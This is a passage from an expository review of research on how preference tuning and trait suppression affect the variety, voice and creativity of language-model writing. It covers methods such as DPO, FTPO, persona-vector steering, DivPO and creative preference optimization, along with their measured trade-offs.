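Asking for another answer can also increase variety. When NoveltyBench kept earlier answers in the conversation and asked for a different one, three leading models became roughly as varied as the human group. Telling a model to give unique answers, without showing it the earlier ones, helped only slightly.

These results suggest that tuning hides more variety than it removes. After DPO, Tulu's poems had 24% of the base model's variety when the researchers asked for one at a time and 67% with verbalized sampling. The two figures aren't quite comparable, because a model writing a list can avoid repeating its earlier answers, as the tuned models in West and Potts' experiment did with numbers.

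Karouzos and colleagues conclude that changes at the time of use can't fix the problem alone. But they tested only switching off the Think models' reasoning, which made answers less accurate and, except for small increases on a few tasks, no more varied. They did not test asking for several answers at once. *Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models* also found that simple changes to prompts and sampling were not enough for book reviews and code, so success seems to depend on the task and the prompt.

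### Other possible causes

Supervised fine-tuning is the best-supported alternative to typicality bias as an explanation for lost variety. Both experiments that tracked a base model through each stage of tuning found that variety fell sharply during supervised fine-tuning. The two causes are compatible, since people who write example answers may also favour familiar text. A model that imitates a few teachers will pick up their habits.

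The chat template, the fixed set of markers that separates a user's message from the model's reply, may also reduce variety. Karouzos and colleagues cite Yun and colleagues (2025), who found that templates have this effect. West and Potts gave each model the prompt format it was designed for, so part of the gap they measured between base and tuned models could come from the format.

It is less clear how the penalty for moving away from the starting model affects variety. In theory, a larger penalty (a higher β) should preserve more of the supervised model's variety. When Kirk and colleagues increased β, quality fell as expected, but so did variety. They did not explain why, but one possible reason is that training stopped well short of the theoretical optimum.

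Olmo's results are also hard to reconcile with the theory, which predicts complete collapse without such a penalty. Reinforcement learning for Think and Instruct didn't use one, but variety changed by only about five points. This may be because the rewards were mostly for answers that a program could check, so they had little effect on how the models wrote stories.

Developers may also want consistent answers. Someone who asks for the dose of a medicine needs the same correct answer every time, and a company may prefer a chatbot that doesn't recommend a different car each day. *Generative Monoculture* found that narrowing made models more likely to write efficient code, but less likely to reflect the range of opinion in book reviews. Training that rewards consistency on tasks like coding could also reduce variety on tasks like reviewing books. No experiment has measured how much each of these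 causes contributes.

### Does less variety mean less creativity?

A tuned model can lose variety and still write better stories than its base version. Karouzos and colleagues had a language model compare stories by Olmo's tuned and base versions, and it chose the tuned versions' stories more than 97% of the time. The versions trained only by reinforcement learning kept nearly all the base model's variety, but their stories beat the base model's only about half the time. LLM judges may be biased towards tuned prose, but people in the poetry contest also preferred a tuned model's poem on three of four topics.

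A model's answers can vary widely just because it fails in many different ways. *Inducing Sustained Creativity LLM*, a paper on getting more unusual ideas from language models, argues that creativity requires variety, but that a model can produce varied answers without being very creative. The small Llama model that gave nearly seven different answers in ten supports the second point.

Someone who asks for one story can't see a lack of variety, but can still lose something by it, because training that favours the most typical answers makes each reader more likely to get one. In the example with three jokes, the chance of hearing the most common joke rose from 50% to 78%. The joke is as funny as before, but the reader is more likely to have heard it already.

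A group can lose variety even if each person gets a good answer. If 30 pupils each ask a chatbot for a metaphor about time and 80.5% of the answers use a river, about 24 of them will hand in a river. The teacher gets a less varied set of homework than 30 people would probably have written on their own, and no pupil can see the problem from their own answer. There is some evidence of this in practice, since Karouzos and colleagues cite earlier findings that people who brainstormed with ChatGPT produced less distinct ideas.

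Giving each user more options may not make a group's work more varied. If a model offers nearly the same five metaphors to every pupil who asks, each pupil has more choice, but the class will still hand in much the same work. *Inducing Sustained Creativity and Diversity in Large Language Models* criticizes some existing methods for increasing variety because they offer a uniform type of "creativity" to every user who asks a similar question.

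## Whether suppressing a single trait dulls the writing

Developers often want to remove one habit, such as flattery or biased remarks, and leave everything else alone. An early study, *Creativity Has Left the Chat: The Price of Debiasing Language Models* (Mohammadi, 2024), compared the base and chat versions of Meta's 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. Meta had tuned the chat version with human feedback. Mohammadi concluded that tuning meant to reduce bias and toxicity may also have made the model less creative.

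In the first experiment, each model invented 100 customers and wrote each customer's review of a coffee machine that connects to a smartwatch.

| | Base model | Chat model |
|---|---|---|
| Nationalities | A wide range | 3 |
| Personality types, out of 16 | 16 | 6 |
| Ages | Under 10 to nearly 70 | 28 to 35 |
| Gender | About 80% male | Nearly all female |
| Average length of a review | 109 characters | 457 characters |

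Almost all of the chat model's customers were delighted, and several called the machine a "game changer". Some of the base model's customers complained that the coffee was cold or the machine was too big for a table.

In the second experiment, each model completed the prompt "Grace Hopper was" 200 times. The chat model's biographies of the computing pioneer fell into four groups, and their average similarity was 0.35, compared with 0.16 for the base model's. When Mohammadi interrupted one of the chat model's biographies with the words "She was not", the model soon returned to a familiar version.

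The third experiment examined the five most likely next tokens at each point in a story about a startup's chief executive. The average entropy, a measure of uncertainty, was 1.48 bits for the base model and 0.96 for the chat model. This is roughly the difference between choosing among 2.8 equally likely tokens and choosing among 1.9.

"Creativity" in this study means variety. Mohammadi did not measure whether the reviews were good or whether their ideas were unusual. Some of the base model's variety came from factual errors. One of its sample biographies gives Hopper a master's degree from Columbia, although she studied at Vassar and Yale. The chat model also made mistakes, such as giving her two different birthdays.

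### What else the tuning changed

The claim is that making one unwanted habit rarer makes the rest of a model's writing worse, less novel or less varied. Losing the habit itself does not count, since that was the aim. A fair test therefore needs two copies of a model that differ only in the suppression, and a measure of something other than the habit.

Mohammadi's two models differ in much more than debiasing. Meta also trained the chat model to follow instructions and hold a conversation, and rewarded it for helpfulness as well as safety. Any of this could have narrowed its answers, and the studies that followed a model through each stage of tuning found that supervised fine-tuning removed the most variety. Nobody tuned a version of Llama 2 for debiasing alone. The chat model's debiasing doesn't look successful either, since the customers it generated were nearly all women and came from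 only three countries.

Mohammadi's own explanation does not depend on debiasing either. In a simplified example, a model starts with equal odds of choosing either of two chatbot names, "Jeepiti" and "Chats and Giggles". The reward model gives "Jeepiti" a higher score, and after four updates the model picks that name at least 90% of the time. Neither name is biased or toxic. If this is how the variety disappeared, rewarding almost any preference in the same way would have had a similar effect.

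*ChatGPT Based Data Augmentation for Improved Parameter-Efficient Debiasing of LLMs* (2024) comes closer to a fair test because its training specifically targeted bias. It reports that general language ability tended to fall along with bias during training. This is evidence that suppressing a trait can weaken a model's general language ability, but that is not the same as creativity.

### Removing thousands of stock phrases

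The best evidence on single habits concerns clichés. In *Antislop*, Paech, Roush and colleagues (2025) had each model write 2,000 stories and compared how often it used words and phrases with how often they appear in human writing. Google's 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 used the name "Elara" about 85,000 times as often as people do. The researchers compiled lists of up to 8,000 overused patterns and tried four ways of suppressing them.

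Token banning, the crudest method, forbids the first token of each listed phrase. If a model splits "catatonic" into "cat" and "atonic", banning the word also blocks every other word that starts with the token "cat". With 8,000 patterns banned, writing quality was 28 out of 100, compared with 67.8 for the unmodified model.

A second method, the Antislop sampler, checks the text as the model writes. When a listed phrase appears, the sampler returns to the phrase's first token, lowers that token's probability and chooses again. It removed every listed phrase, and quality was slightly higher than the untouched model's. But the backtracking reduced writing speed by 69% to 96%.

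The other two methods train the suppression into the model. Suppose the model is about to continue "Once upon a time, Princess" with "Elara". Final token preference optimization (FTPO), the researchers' own method, lowers the raw score of that token and raises the scores of several alternatives, such as "Nadia" and "Freya". It stops raising an alternative's score once that alternative leads "Elara" by a set margin, and it penalizes changes to the scores of all other tokens. DPO can train on the same examples, but it raises only one alternative at a time and doesn't stop at a set margin.

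| Gemma 3 with 12 billion parameters | Listed phrases removed | Writing quality | Long stories | Diversity of vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched | 0% | 67.8 | 51.3 | 100 |
| FTPO, 2,000 patterns | 92% | 68.9 | 47.5 | 101 |
| FTPO, 8,000 patterns | 83% | 67.5 | 52.3 | 95 |
| DPO, 2,000 patterns | 82% | 63.0 | 36.6 | 91 |
| DPO, 8,000 patterns | 81% | 54.6 | 26.9 | 74 |

With 8,000 patterns, both methods removed just over four fifths of the listed phrases. The DPO model lost 13 points of writing quality, and the FTPO model lost less than one. If the writing had depended on those phrases, both models should have become worse. The damage seems to have come from other changes that DPO made.

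FTPO can cause the same damage without its safeguards. When the researchers switched off the margin at which it stops adjusting the model, it removed 98% of the listed phrases, but quality fell to 19.6. When they tightened the penalty on changing the scores of the tokens being trained, quality rose to 69.7, but only 56% of the phrases disappeared. A developer therefore has to choose how strongly to suppress the phrases as well as which method to use.

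The sampler can also make an overused word rare without banning it. It multiplies the probability of an unwanted token by 10 to the power −10s, where s is an adjustable strength. Suppose a user asks for an essay on tapestry weaving, and "tapestry" is on the list of unwanted words. Where the essay needs the word, "tapestry" has a probability of 0.99, and the next candidate, "mural", has 0.0005. With s at 0.2, the probability of "tapestry" falls to 0.0099. That is still about 20 times the probability of "mural", which is too unlikely to be considered, so the essay can still use "tapestry". In a test with s at 0.4, the sampler removed about 90% of listed phrases from ordinary stories but allowed them when the prompt demanded them.

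These results are more convincing on quality than on novelty or variety. GPT-5 scored quality with a rubric that focused on formatting, coherence and repetition, so the score would drop more readily for a broken story than for a dull one. Claude Sonnet 4 scored the long stories, and no human readers took part.

The vocabulary score is also a weak guide to creativity, because it measures the range of words, and a model can tell the same story in many different words, as Olmo's Think version did. *SlopBench* (Roongta, Gaddipati and Huynh, 2026), a test of repetitive machine writing, found that all 18 models tested had a more diverse vocabulary than people did in emails, essays, social posts and workplace chat.

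FTPO also takes its alternatives from tokens to which the model already assigned high probability, so it may replace "Princess Elara" with the model's second most typical name for a princess. The suppression rate would not reveal this, because it covers only the phrases on the list.

### Suppressing a trait through internal activity

Flattery is harder to capture in a list than specific phrases are. In 2025, Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced persona vectors, which are directions in a model's internal activity that correspond to traits such as sycophancy or a tendency to make things up. A developer can weaken a trait by subtracting its vector while the model writes. Another method, called preventative steering, adds the vector during fine-tuning and removes it afterwards. Because the added vector already supplies the trait, there is less pressure on the model to learn it from the training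 data.

Chen and Arditi (2025), in *Follow-up experiments on preventative steering*, compared how the two methods affect a model's ability to learn new facts. They taught a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters 1,000 facts about events after its training data ended. Its accuracy on those facts rose from 6% to 93%, but it also made up more answers to other questions. Both methods brought the made-up answers back to their original level. Accuracy on the new facts fell to 37% when the vector was subtracted during use, while it was 79% with preventative steering.

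The same pattern appeared on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Subtracting the vector during use lowered the score considerably, while preventative steering barely changed it. But MMLU doesn't test story writing, so a model could keep its score and still start every story with the same character.

A model's behavior can also change in other ways while its ability scores stay steady. In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) applied preventative steering to three models while fine-tuning them on data that encouraged a trait. MMLU scores varied by no more than 2.1 points as the steering grew stronger, and the answers remained coherent. Yet steering against made-up answers greatly changed how often the models gave in to harmful requests. On one test, the success rate of such requests fell from 72.3% to 4.4% for a small Qwen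 model, while the trait of making up answers was still present at 77.3%.

That side effect happened to be welcome, and it may have partly restored refusals that the fine-tuning data seems to have weakened. Each result also comes from a single run. Still, the researchers found the change only because they tested for it, and they would need a separate test to detect a loss of imagination.

Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) looked for side effects more systematically in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*. They steered three open models towards or away from about 50 behaviours, one at a time, during use. A language model then scored the answers on 67 behaviours, usually on a scale from 1 to 4. Steering one behaviour significantly changed an average of 22 to 33 others, depending on the model. The median change was 0.20 to 0.25 points, compared with about 0.007 for steering in a random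 direction.

Most of the variation was a trade-off between elaborate and terse answers. Steering the smallest model towards minimal answers made it give fewer examples and take less initiative. A developer who suppresses long-windedness this way might also lose the unexpected examples that make an answer worth reading.

Side effects don't always make writing duller, though. In the same model, steering towards clear policy explanations made promotional copy 0.89 points less punchy across the full range of steering. Ong and colleagues estimate each effect by fitting a straight line through several positive and negative strengths, which implies that suppressing clear policy explanations would make the copy punchier. Human confirmation is limited. One of the researchers rated samples for 15 behaviours and agreed closely with the language model's scores on only four.

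The strength of the intervention also matters. *Steering at the Source* (2026) found that suppressing a trait too strongly made a model's text less coherent. Amplifying a trait reduced coherence sooner and more sharply.

### Measuring originality with human readers

Few of these experiments measured originality. *CreativityNeuro* (2026) did, but it aimed to raise creativity, not to suppress a habit. Its method alters a model's weights, and people judged the results. One task, the Alternative Uses Task, asks for unusual uses of everyday objects. Originality on this task rose by an average of 0.36 standard deviations across six models, and the increase was statistically significant in four. If the ratings follow a bell curve, an answer from an altered model would be rated more original than one from an unaltered model about 60% of the time.

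The study also found that steering a model's internal activity did about as well as changing its weights on a simpler test, naming words that are as unrelated as possible (93.9 against 94.1). But the gain did not reliably carry over to the tasks that people judged. A developer who checked a suppressed model only on a word test could therefore miss a loss that readers would notice.

Researchers could use the same human ratings to settle much of the argument about suppression. They could remove flattery from a copy of a model, then ask people to rate the originality of stories from both versions without knowing which is which.

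### Two complaints about ChatGPT

OpenAI reduced flattery in GPT-5, which it released in August 2025, and many users complained that the new model felt cold. OpenAI made GPT-4o available again to paying users and then made GPT-5 warmer, saying that its tests showed no rise in sycophancy. If those tests were right, the first version had lost more warmth than reducing flattery required.

The case can't show that removing flattery caused the coldness, because GPT-5 was a new model that differed from GPT-4o in many ways, much as Llama 2's chat model differed from its base. The complaints were also about warmth, and a cold model can still write an original story.

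In January 2026, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, reportedly admitted that writing had got worse in GPT-5.2 because the company had put most of its effort into abilities such as reasoning and coding. Neglect is a different problem from trait suppression, but a user who notices flatter prose cannot tell the two apart. A user also cannot tell whether an instruction such as the one against goblins has affected the rest of the writing.

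### Voice and cliché

Nathan Lambert, the textbook author, argues more broadly in his essay *Why AI writing is mid* (2025) that training on averaged preferences, and towards several competing goals at once, removes a model's voice. A distinctive style pleases some readers and irritates others, so averaging their preferences favours a milder style.

Some evidence suggests that such averages represent few individuals. Roongta and colleagues cite a study that estimated a separate ranking of models for each of 115 people who voted in an online arena. The average correlation between a person's ranking and the overall ranking was only 0.04, although it was 0.43 under another ranking method.

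The argument that suppressing traits dulls writing is stronger for many traits than for one. Suppose a developer has 20 style rules, and each forbids a feature that appears in 5% of good answers. If the features occur independently, only 36% of good answers break none of the rules. Each rule could therefore look harmless when tested alone, even though together they exclude most good answers.

The opposing view is that clichés are a failure of creativity. A model that calls every heroine Elara is repeating its most probable choice, and its voice does not depend on the name. The best support for this view comes from Paech and colleagues, whose work suggests that most of 8,000 patterns could be removed without lowering quality. This also answers part of Lambert's argument, because thousands of small prohibitions together caused no visible loss. But those prohibitions covered particular words,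 and a rule against playfulness or strong opinions would affect much more of a story.

*Multiple Token Divergence* (2025) gives some support to both sides. It used a small module to predict a model's upcoming tokens, and steered the model slightly away from those the module could easily predict. The model wrote 96 stories at each setting, and an LLM judge scored them on 21 criteria. Mild steering gave the best overall scores, a statistically significant improvement, but it also tended to make the stories more overwrought, with more purple prose.

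### What readers want removed

Someone has to decide which writing habits are bad before developers can remove them. In *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text* (2025), Shaib, Chakrabarty and colleagues asked 19 people with experience in fields such as writing, linguistics and philosophy to define "slop". Their answers covered three themes: how much useful information a text contains, whether that information is accurate and unbiased, and how well the text is written. Relevance came up most often, in nine answers, while tone came up in three.

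Three professional copy-editors then read news articles and answers to search questions. They first decided whether each text was slop, then marked the faulty passages. Their agreement on the overall verdict, measured by Cohen's kappa, ranged from −0.12 to 0.11 between pairs of editors, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. A second measure, which is less affected when one verdict is rare, ranged from 0.07 to 0.21.

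The editors agreed much better on where the problems were. In the news articles, 64% to 80% of the passages they marked overlapped with another editor's. They agreed less on what was wrong. Agreement was reasonable for inaccuracy and bias but poor for tone and structure, which are the faults that style rules usually address. If a developer asks raters to mark down slop, the raters may therefore penalize different things.

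Roongta and colleagues at the company Slashy tried to avoid this by counting writing habits that anyone can check. They gave 18 models 112 everyday writing tasks and collected nearly 20,000 answers. Their score combines excess length, repeated openings, unusually even paragraphs and stock expressions. Kimi K2.6 had the lowest score, at 21.1, and Mistral Large the highest, at 40.6.

Between those two, the order depended heavily on the weight given to each habit. The researchers tried 500 random sets of weights, and none reproduced the full ranking. Mistral Large came last in 97% of them, but Kimi came first in only 58%. An AI detector, a measure of vocabulary and votes from visitors to a website did not confirm the order either. The website's own ranking, which includes those votes, rated Muse Spark 1.1 the cleanest of the 18 models, while the published score put it seventeenth.

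A habit that is easy to count may still be a fault in only some kinds of writing. Words known as signs of machine writing, such as "delve" and "tapestry", were typically no more common in the models' answers than in human writing, so a rule against them would have achieved little on these tasks. The clearest difference was in the use of em dashes. The models averaged between 1.5 and 16.5 per 1,000 words, while people hardly used them in the older emails, blogs, tweets and chat messages used for comparison. A rule against em dashes would therefore make a model's emails more like people's, but it would make its fiction less like that of the novelists in Meta's experiment.

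## Training for quality and variety together

Developers can reward variety directly instead of only suppressing habits. This tests whether controlling a model inevitably reduces variety or whether the loss results from what the training rewarded.

The formula for the training target supports the second explanation. Raters' taste for familiar text acts as a bonus for answers that are already probable under the base model. Suppose a developer adds the opposite, a rarity bonus of −γ · log p₀, where p₀ is the answer's probability in the reference model and γ (gamma) sets the bonus's strength. By the same algebra as before, the target then raises p₀ to the power 1 − γ/β, whereas typicality bias raised it to 1 + α/β.

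The three equally good coffee jokes from the earlier example start with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. If β is 0.1 and γ is 0.05, the exponent is 0.5 and the probabilities become 0.42, 0.32 and 0.26. If γ equals β, the exponent is zero and all three jokes are equally likely.

The bonus is risky because p₀ also reflects what the model has learned about grammar and sense. As the exponent approaches zero, only the measure of usefulness keeps nonsense out, so its mistakes matter more. If γ exceeds β, the rarest joke becomes the most common. Three methods published in 2025 apply the same idea to DPO in different ways, but none uses exactly this formula.

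### Choosing rare winners and common losers

For each pair of answers, DPO minimises this loss:

L = −log σ(β log(p(w)/p₀(w)) − β log(p(l)/p₀(l)))

Here w is the winning answer, l is the losing answer, p is an answer's probability under the model being trained, and σ is the logistic function. The loss falls as the winning answer becomes more likely, and the losing answer less likely, relative to the reference model.

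Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Diverse Preference Optimization* (DivPO), kept this loss but changed which pairs the model learns from. When a reward model picks the pairs, developers commonly take the highest-scoring answer as the winner and the lowest-scoring one as the loser. DivPO also has the model write many answers and scores them, but it then forms one pool of answers near the top score and another of answers near the bottom. A setting called ρ (rho) fixes the width of each pool as a percentage of the range between the best and worst scores. DivPO takes the rarest answer in the top pool as the winner and the most common answer in the bottom pool as the loser. It can judge rarity by the model's own probability for an answer, by how often the answer's words appear in the pool, or by an LLM judge.

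Suppose a model suggests titles for a story about a lighthouse keeper. The numbers are invented, and other titles make up the rest of its answers.

| Title | Quality score | Share of the model's answers |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Light | 9.0 | 40% |
| Salt on the Stairs | 8.4 | 2% |
| The Lighthouse Keeper | 4.6 | 30% |
| Lamp Lamp Sea | 4.0 | 1% |

Ordinary pair selection would choose "The Last Light" as the winner and "Lamp Lamp Sea" as the loser. Training on this pair would make the most common title even more common and discourage one the model hardly ever writes. The scores span 5 points, so with ρ at 20%, the possible winners score at least 8.0 and the possible losers at most 5.0. DivPO would choose "Salt on the Stairs" as the winner and "The Lighthouse Keeper" as the loser.

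In this example, DivPO does not directly train the model to avoid "Lamp Lamp Sea". When the researchers had an 8-billion-parameter Llama model generate fictional people, they added training pairs in which a valid answer was preferred to an invalid one, to limit any loss of quality.

Each invented person had a first name, a city of birth and an occupation, in a fixed data format. The reward depended only on the format, so in theory DPO should have kept the valid answers in their original proportions. Instead, DPO lost variety when the model trained on answers it wrote during training. On average, the number of different names, cities or occupations was 8.5% of the number of valid answers, compared with 54.1% for DivPO. Over 99% of answers were valid with either method. The paper's abstract describes the gap as "45.6% more diverse", but that is the difference in percentage points, and DivPO's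 figure is more than six times as high as DPO's.

In another experiment, models listed five words that could appear in a story with a given title. With ρ at 30%, DivPO's lists were 74.6% more varied than DPO's and scored 6.4% lower on quality. For the title "The Eyes of the World", 16 lists from the DPO model contained 31 different words, with "witness" appearing 11 times. DivPO's lists contained 58 different words and had the same average score.

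The abstract calls the 74.6% a gain in story diversity, although it comes from these short lists. To get actual stories, the researchers had the original Llama model write a paragraph from each list.

| Source of the keywords | Different words in the stories | Quality score |
|---|---|---|
| Original Llama | 766 | 0.1609 |
| DPO | 708 | 0.1638 |
| DivPO, ρ = 10% | 737 | 0.1625 |
| DivPO, ρ = 30% | 814 | 0.1600 |
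| DivPO, ρ = 50% | 921 | 0.1528 |

The gain in variety over DPO is much smaller here. With ρ at 30%, variety is 15% higher than with DPO and the quality score is 2.3% lower. With ρ at 50%, variety is 30% higher and quality is 6.7% lower. A developer can choose a setting within this range, but more variety still means some loss of quality.

Word counts also rise when stories get longer, so *Diverse, not Short* (2025) proposes a way of selecting pairs that controls for length. It also tests a version of DivPO that draws winners from the top quarter of answers and losers from the bottom quarter.

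### Giving unusual winners more weight

*Modifying Large Language Model Post-Training for Diverse Creative Writing* (2025), by Chung, Padmakumar and colleagues, used stories from a Reddit forum where one person posts a premise and others write stories based on it. The training data had about 421,000 stories for 96,000 premises. In each pair of stories, the one with more upvotes was treated as the better one.

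Their method gives each story a deviation, δ (delta), which is its average distance from the other stories on the same premise. They measured distance with embeddings of meaning, of style, or of both. They then rescaled the deviations so that the most typical story scores zero and the average for each premise is 1. The loss for a pair becomes

δ(w) · L

If four stories have evenly spaced deviations, their weights are 0, 0.67, 1.33 and 2. A pair won by the most unusual story counts double, and a pair won by the most typical story doesn't count.

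This weighting can change which answer the model learns to prefer. Suppose readers choose a conventional ending over a strange one in 60 of 100 comparisons. If the pairs won by the strange ending have a weight of 2 and the others have a weight of 1, the strange ending's 40 wins count as 80, and the model trains as if readers had preferred it 57% of the time. Preference training then exaggerates that preference, as it does any other. The method can therefore preserve a good answer that only a minority likes, but it can also train the model to prefer an answer that most readers rejected.

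The best model, based on Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, wrote stories almost as varied as the human ones. The Decoder's *Midjourney develops new method to improve LLMs creative writing range* reports that the method increased variety by 23% and lowered the quality score by 5%.

Five of the researchers also compared sets of four summarised stories without knowing which model had written them. The table omits comparisons they found too hard to decide.

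| Comparison | Set with the best story | More varied set |
|---|---|---|
| New method against GPT-4o | 68% to 24% | 100% to 0% |
| New method against ordinary DPO | 50% to 34% | 62% to 26% |

The difference in quality from ordinary DPO was not statistically significant. The comparison was also based on which set contained the best story, which favours a varied set because one with three weak stories and one excellent one could still win.

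The comparison with GPT-4o doesn't isolate the effect of the weighting, because even models trained on the Reddit stories with ordinary methods gave more varied answers than GPT-4o. Chung and colleagues suggest that this was because the data had several people's responses to each premise. Olmo's Think version, by contrast, lost much of its variety after learning from only two other models.

When the researchers limited the data to four stories per premise, quality fell, probably because more of the winning stories had a weight of zero. Setting a minimum weight of 0.1 brought quality back to DPO's level but reduced the extra variety. In these tests with limited data, the method's stories were more varied than DivPO's but usually scored slightly lower on quality.

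### Scoring several aspects of creativity

Ismayilzada, Laverghetta and colleagues (2025), in *Creative Preference Optimization*, extended the weighting to four scores for the winning answer:

(λ₁ · diversity + λ₂ · novelty + λ₃ · surprise + λ₄ · quality) · L

Each λ (lambda) weights one score, and every score runs from 0 to 1. Diversity is the answer's distance from other preferred answers to the same prompt. Novelty is how far apart in meaning the answer's words are from one another, relative to the same measure for those other answers. Surprise is perplexity, which is high when another language model assigns the text a low probability. A reward model supplies the quality score.

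Because the scores are added, a high score can make up for a low one. With equal weights, a winner that scores 0.9 for surprise and 0.1 for quality counts as much as one that scores 0.1 and 0.9. This risk is limited because people had already rated every winner more creative than the loser.

Those ratings came from a collection of more than 200,000 human responses to over 30 psychological tests of creativity. The researchers used about 42,000 pairs to train Llama and Mistral models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Even ordinary DPO on these pairs produced answers with higher novelty, diversity and surprise scores than GPT-4o and other existing models. This is some of the best evidence that the choice of reward matters, because the same algorithm had narrowed other models' answers when raters judged general helpfulness instead of creativity.

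Adding the quality score to the diversity, novelty or surprise score raised quality but lowered the score for the targeted aspect. People made 320 comparisons of completed sentences, without being told that models had written them. The version trained for diversity, novelty and surprise beat every model it was compared with, and the version that also included quality did slightly worse. People judged overall creativity, so their choices don't show which answers were better in other ways.

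Ismayilzada and colleagues also noticed that their models were more likely to write unsafe or toxic answers, even when the prompt didn't ask for them, though they did not measure the increase. The training data included tests of malevolent creativity, which may be part of the reason.

### Learning from one author at a time

These three methods encourage a model to give different answers. A distinctive voice is a separate goal, which a model can pursue by imitating one writer. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) tested this by asking 28 writers from leading American creative-writing programmes and three models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) to imitate acclaimed authors in passages of up to 450 words. The writers and models all received 20 sample passages, a description of the author's style and details of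 what the new passage should contain.

The researchers then fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o on the complete works of each of 30 living authors. They cut the books into short passages, had GPT-4o describe the content of each passage, and trained each copy to write the passages from their descriptions. The training was supervised fine-tuning, with no raters or reward model.

The same 28 writers judged the results, though never their own work, along with 516 university-educated general readers. They didn't know which passages came from models. The table shows how often each group chose the model's passage over the writer's.

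| Readers and question | Prompted models | Fine-tuned models |
|---|---|---|
| Trained writers: closer to the author's style | 29% | 74% |
| Trained writers: better writing | 27% | 58% |
| General readers: closer to the author's style | 51% | 80% |
| General readers: better writing | 57% | 70% |

The first column is calculated from the published odds ratios and combines all three models, so it differs from the figures for ChatGPT alone. Each odds ratio is the square of the ordinary odds, because it divides the odds of choosing the model by the odds of choosing the human. Trained writers' preference for the fine-tuned models' style, for example, has an odds ratio of 8.16, which is equivalent to about three wins to one, not eight.

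After fine-tuning, both groups preferred the models' writing, general readers more strongly. An AI detector flagged 97% of the prompted passages and 3% of the fine-tuned ones. Before fine-tuning, clichés explained about 16% of the link between a passage looking machine-written and trained writers not choosing it. Afterwards, they explained almost none of it. Models with more of an author's text to train on didn't imitate that author noticeably better. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026) reports the same reversal among expert readers. It also reports that many writers, after learning which passages they had preferred, began to see the value of writing in the process rather than the result.

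The human competitors were imitators too, so the study doesn't show that a model writes better than Margaret Atwood or Han Kang. Each fine-tuned model contributed only one passage, which readers compared with three human ones, so the study can't show how much a model's passages would vary. It also tested how well models match an existing author, which is nearly the opposite of novelty.

### Why a narrow target can have more voice

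Lambert argues that averaging preferences removes a model's voice. To illustrate with invented scores, suppose half the raters give ornate prose 9 out of 10 and spare prose 3, while the other half do the reverse. Everyone gives a middling style 7. The ornate and spare styles both average 6, so the middling one wins although it is nobody's favourite. Training a model on a single ornate author avoids this compromise.

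An author's habits also depend on one another. Long sentences may work because the vocabulary is plain, and fragments may work because the narrator is frightened. Averaging across authors can separate these habits, and a rubric that singles out one can exaggerate it, as happened with sentence length in Meta's story-writing experiment.

This explanation fits the results, but Chakrabarty and colleagues didn't test it directly. To do that, they would have needed to train another model on all 30 authors' books together. If that model had done as well, the benefit would have come from the good books rather than the narrow target.

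Training a model toward a narrow target strengthens its voice but does not add variety. A company could get both by offering 30 models with different voices, but each model might still repeat itself. Verbalized sampling, which involves prompting a model for several answers at once, could help with that repetition.

### What distance scores miss

Most of these methods measure variety by the distance between texts, but a high average distance doesn't guarantee many ideas. Suppose a model gives eight answers, four copies of one idea and four of another. If the two ideas are a distance of 1 apart, the average distance over all pairs is 0.57. Eight different ideas, each 0.5 from the others, would average only 0.5, so the set with two ideas would score higher.

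*Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses* (Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) uses a determinantal point process, a mathematical model that favours sets of dissimilar items. The process scores a set of answers by the determinant of a table of their similarities, which can be pictured as the volume the answers span. Two identical answers reduce that volume to zero, so copies can't earn credit.

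Rewarding distance can also favor answers that ignore the request. Chung and colleagues gave their models the premise "Why are you shaking, my love? You are king now." GPT-4o mostly wrote about nervous new rulers. The model trained for variety wrote about a bear prince and a president who can't bring himself to kill. It also wrote about a couple sheltering from a storm and a child who meets spirits while diving. Judging by their summaries, these last two are far from the other stories partly because they seem to have little to do with becoming king.

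Ismayilzada and colleagues' scores have similar weaknesses. Perplexity is high both for an original image and for nonsense, such as the strings of ominous nouns that OpenAI's models rated highly in Heilig's tests. The novelty score measures a difference in either direction, so an answer can score higher because its words are unusually close in meaning. Ismayilzada and colleagues also used the same formulas for novelty, diversity and surprise in training and in their main evaluation, which makes the human comparisons more important.

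The quality scores are also imperfect. Chung and colleagues trained a reward model to predict upvotes, and its predictions had a rank correlation of only 0.51 with actual upvotes. It also scored human stories lower than GPT-4o's, although it was trained on votes on human stories. A small drop in such a score may therefore correspond to a larger loss that readers would notice, or to no loss at all.

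The most serious objection is that models can score as more varied on these measures while still telling stories of the same shape. *Rethinking Post-training Diversity Collapse* found that stories became less varied in their emotional arcs and types of opening, even after training designed to preserve diversity. The paper tentatively suggests that training exploits and amplifies preferences hidden in the reward. If raters slightly prefer hopeful endings, a model could change every character and setting and still end every story with hope. *Narrative Flattening* (2026) similarly argues that changes of theme and swings of emotion are part of creative writing rather than noise to remove.

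*RISE-RL* (2026) uses an LLM judge instead of distance scores to compare the diversity of answers. Such a judge could detect that ten stories have the same emotional arc, but it may also favor particular kinds of oddness.

### Newer methods and the question of scale

DPO usually learns from a fixed set of pairs, whereas many chat models learn from answers they write during training. *Creative Priming* (2026) describes a version of GRPO that rewards variety in this second kind of training. It multiplies each answer's quality score by its diversity score, and optionally by its distance from a reference set, so a high score on one measure can't make up for a very low score on another. But the model may still learn to give up quality for variety, because an answer with 0.6 for both quality and diversity earns 0.36, while one with 0.9 for quality and 0.2 for diversity earns 0.18.

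Developers can also intervene before preference training. *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026) first trains a base model further on creative texts, then uses reinforcement learning to encourage variety. The training on creative texts is meant to give the reinforcement learning step a wider range of writing to draw on.

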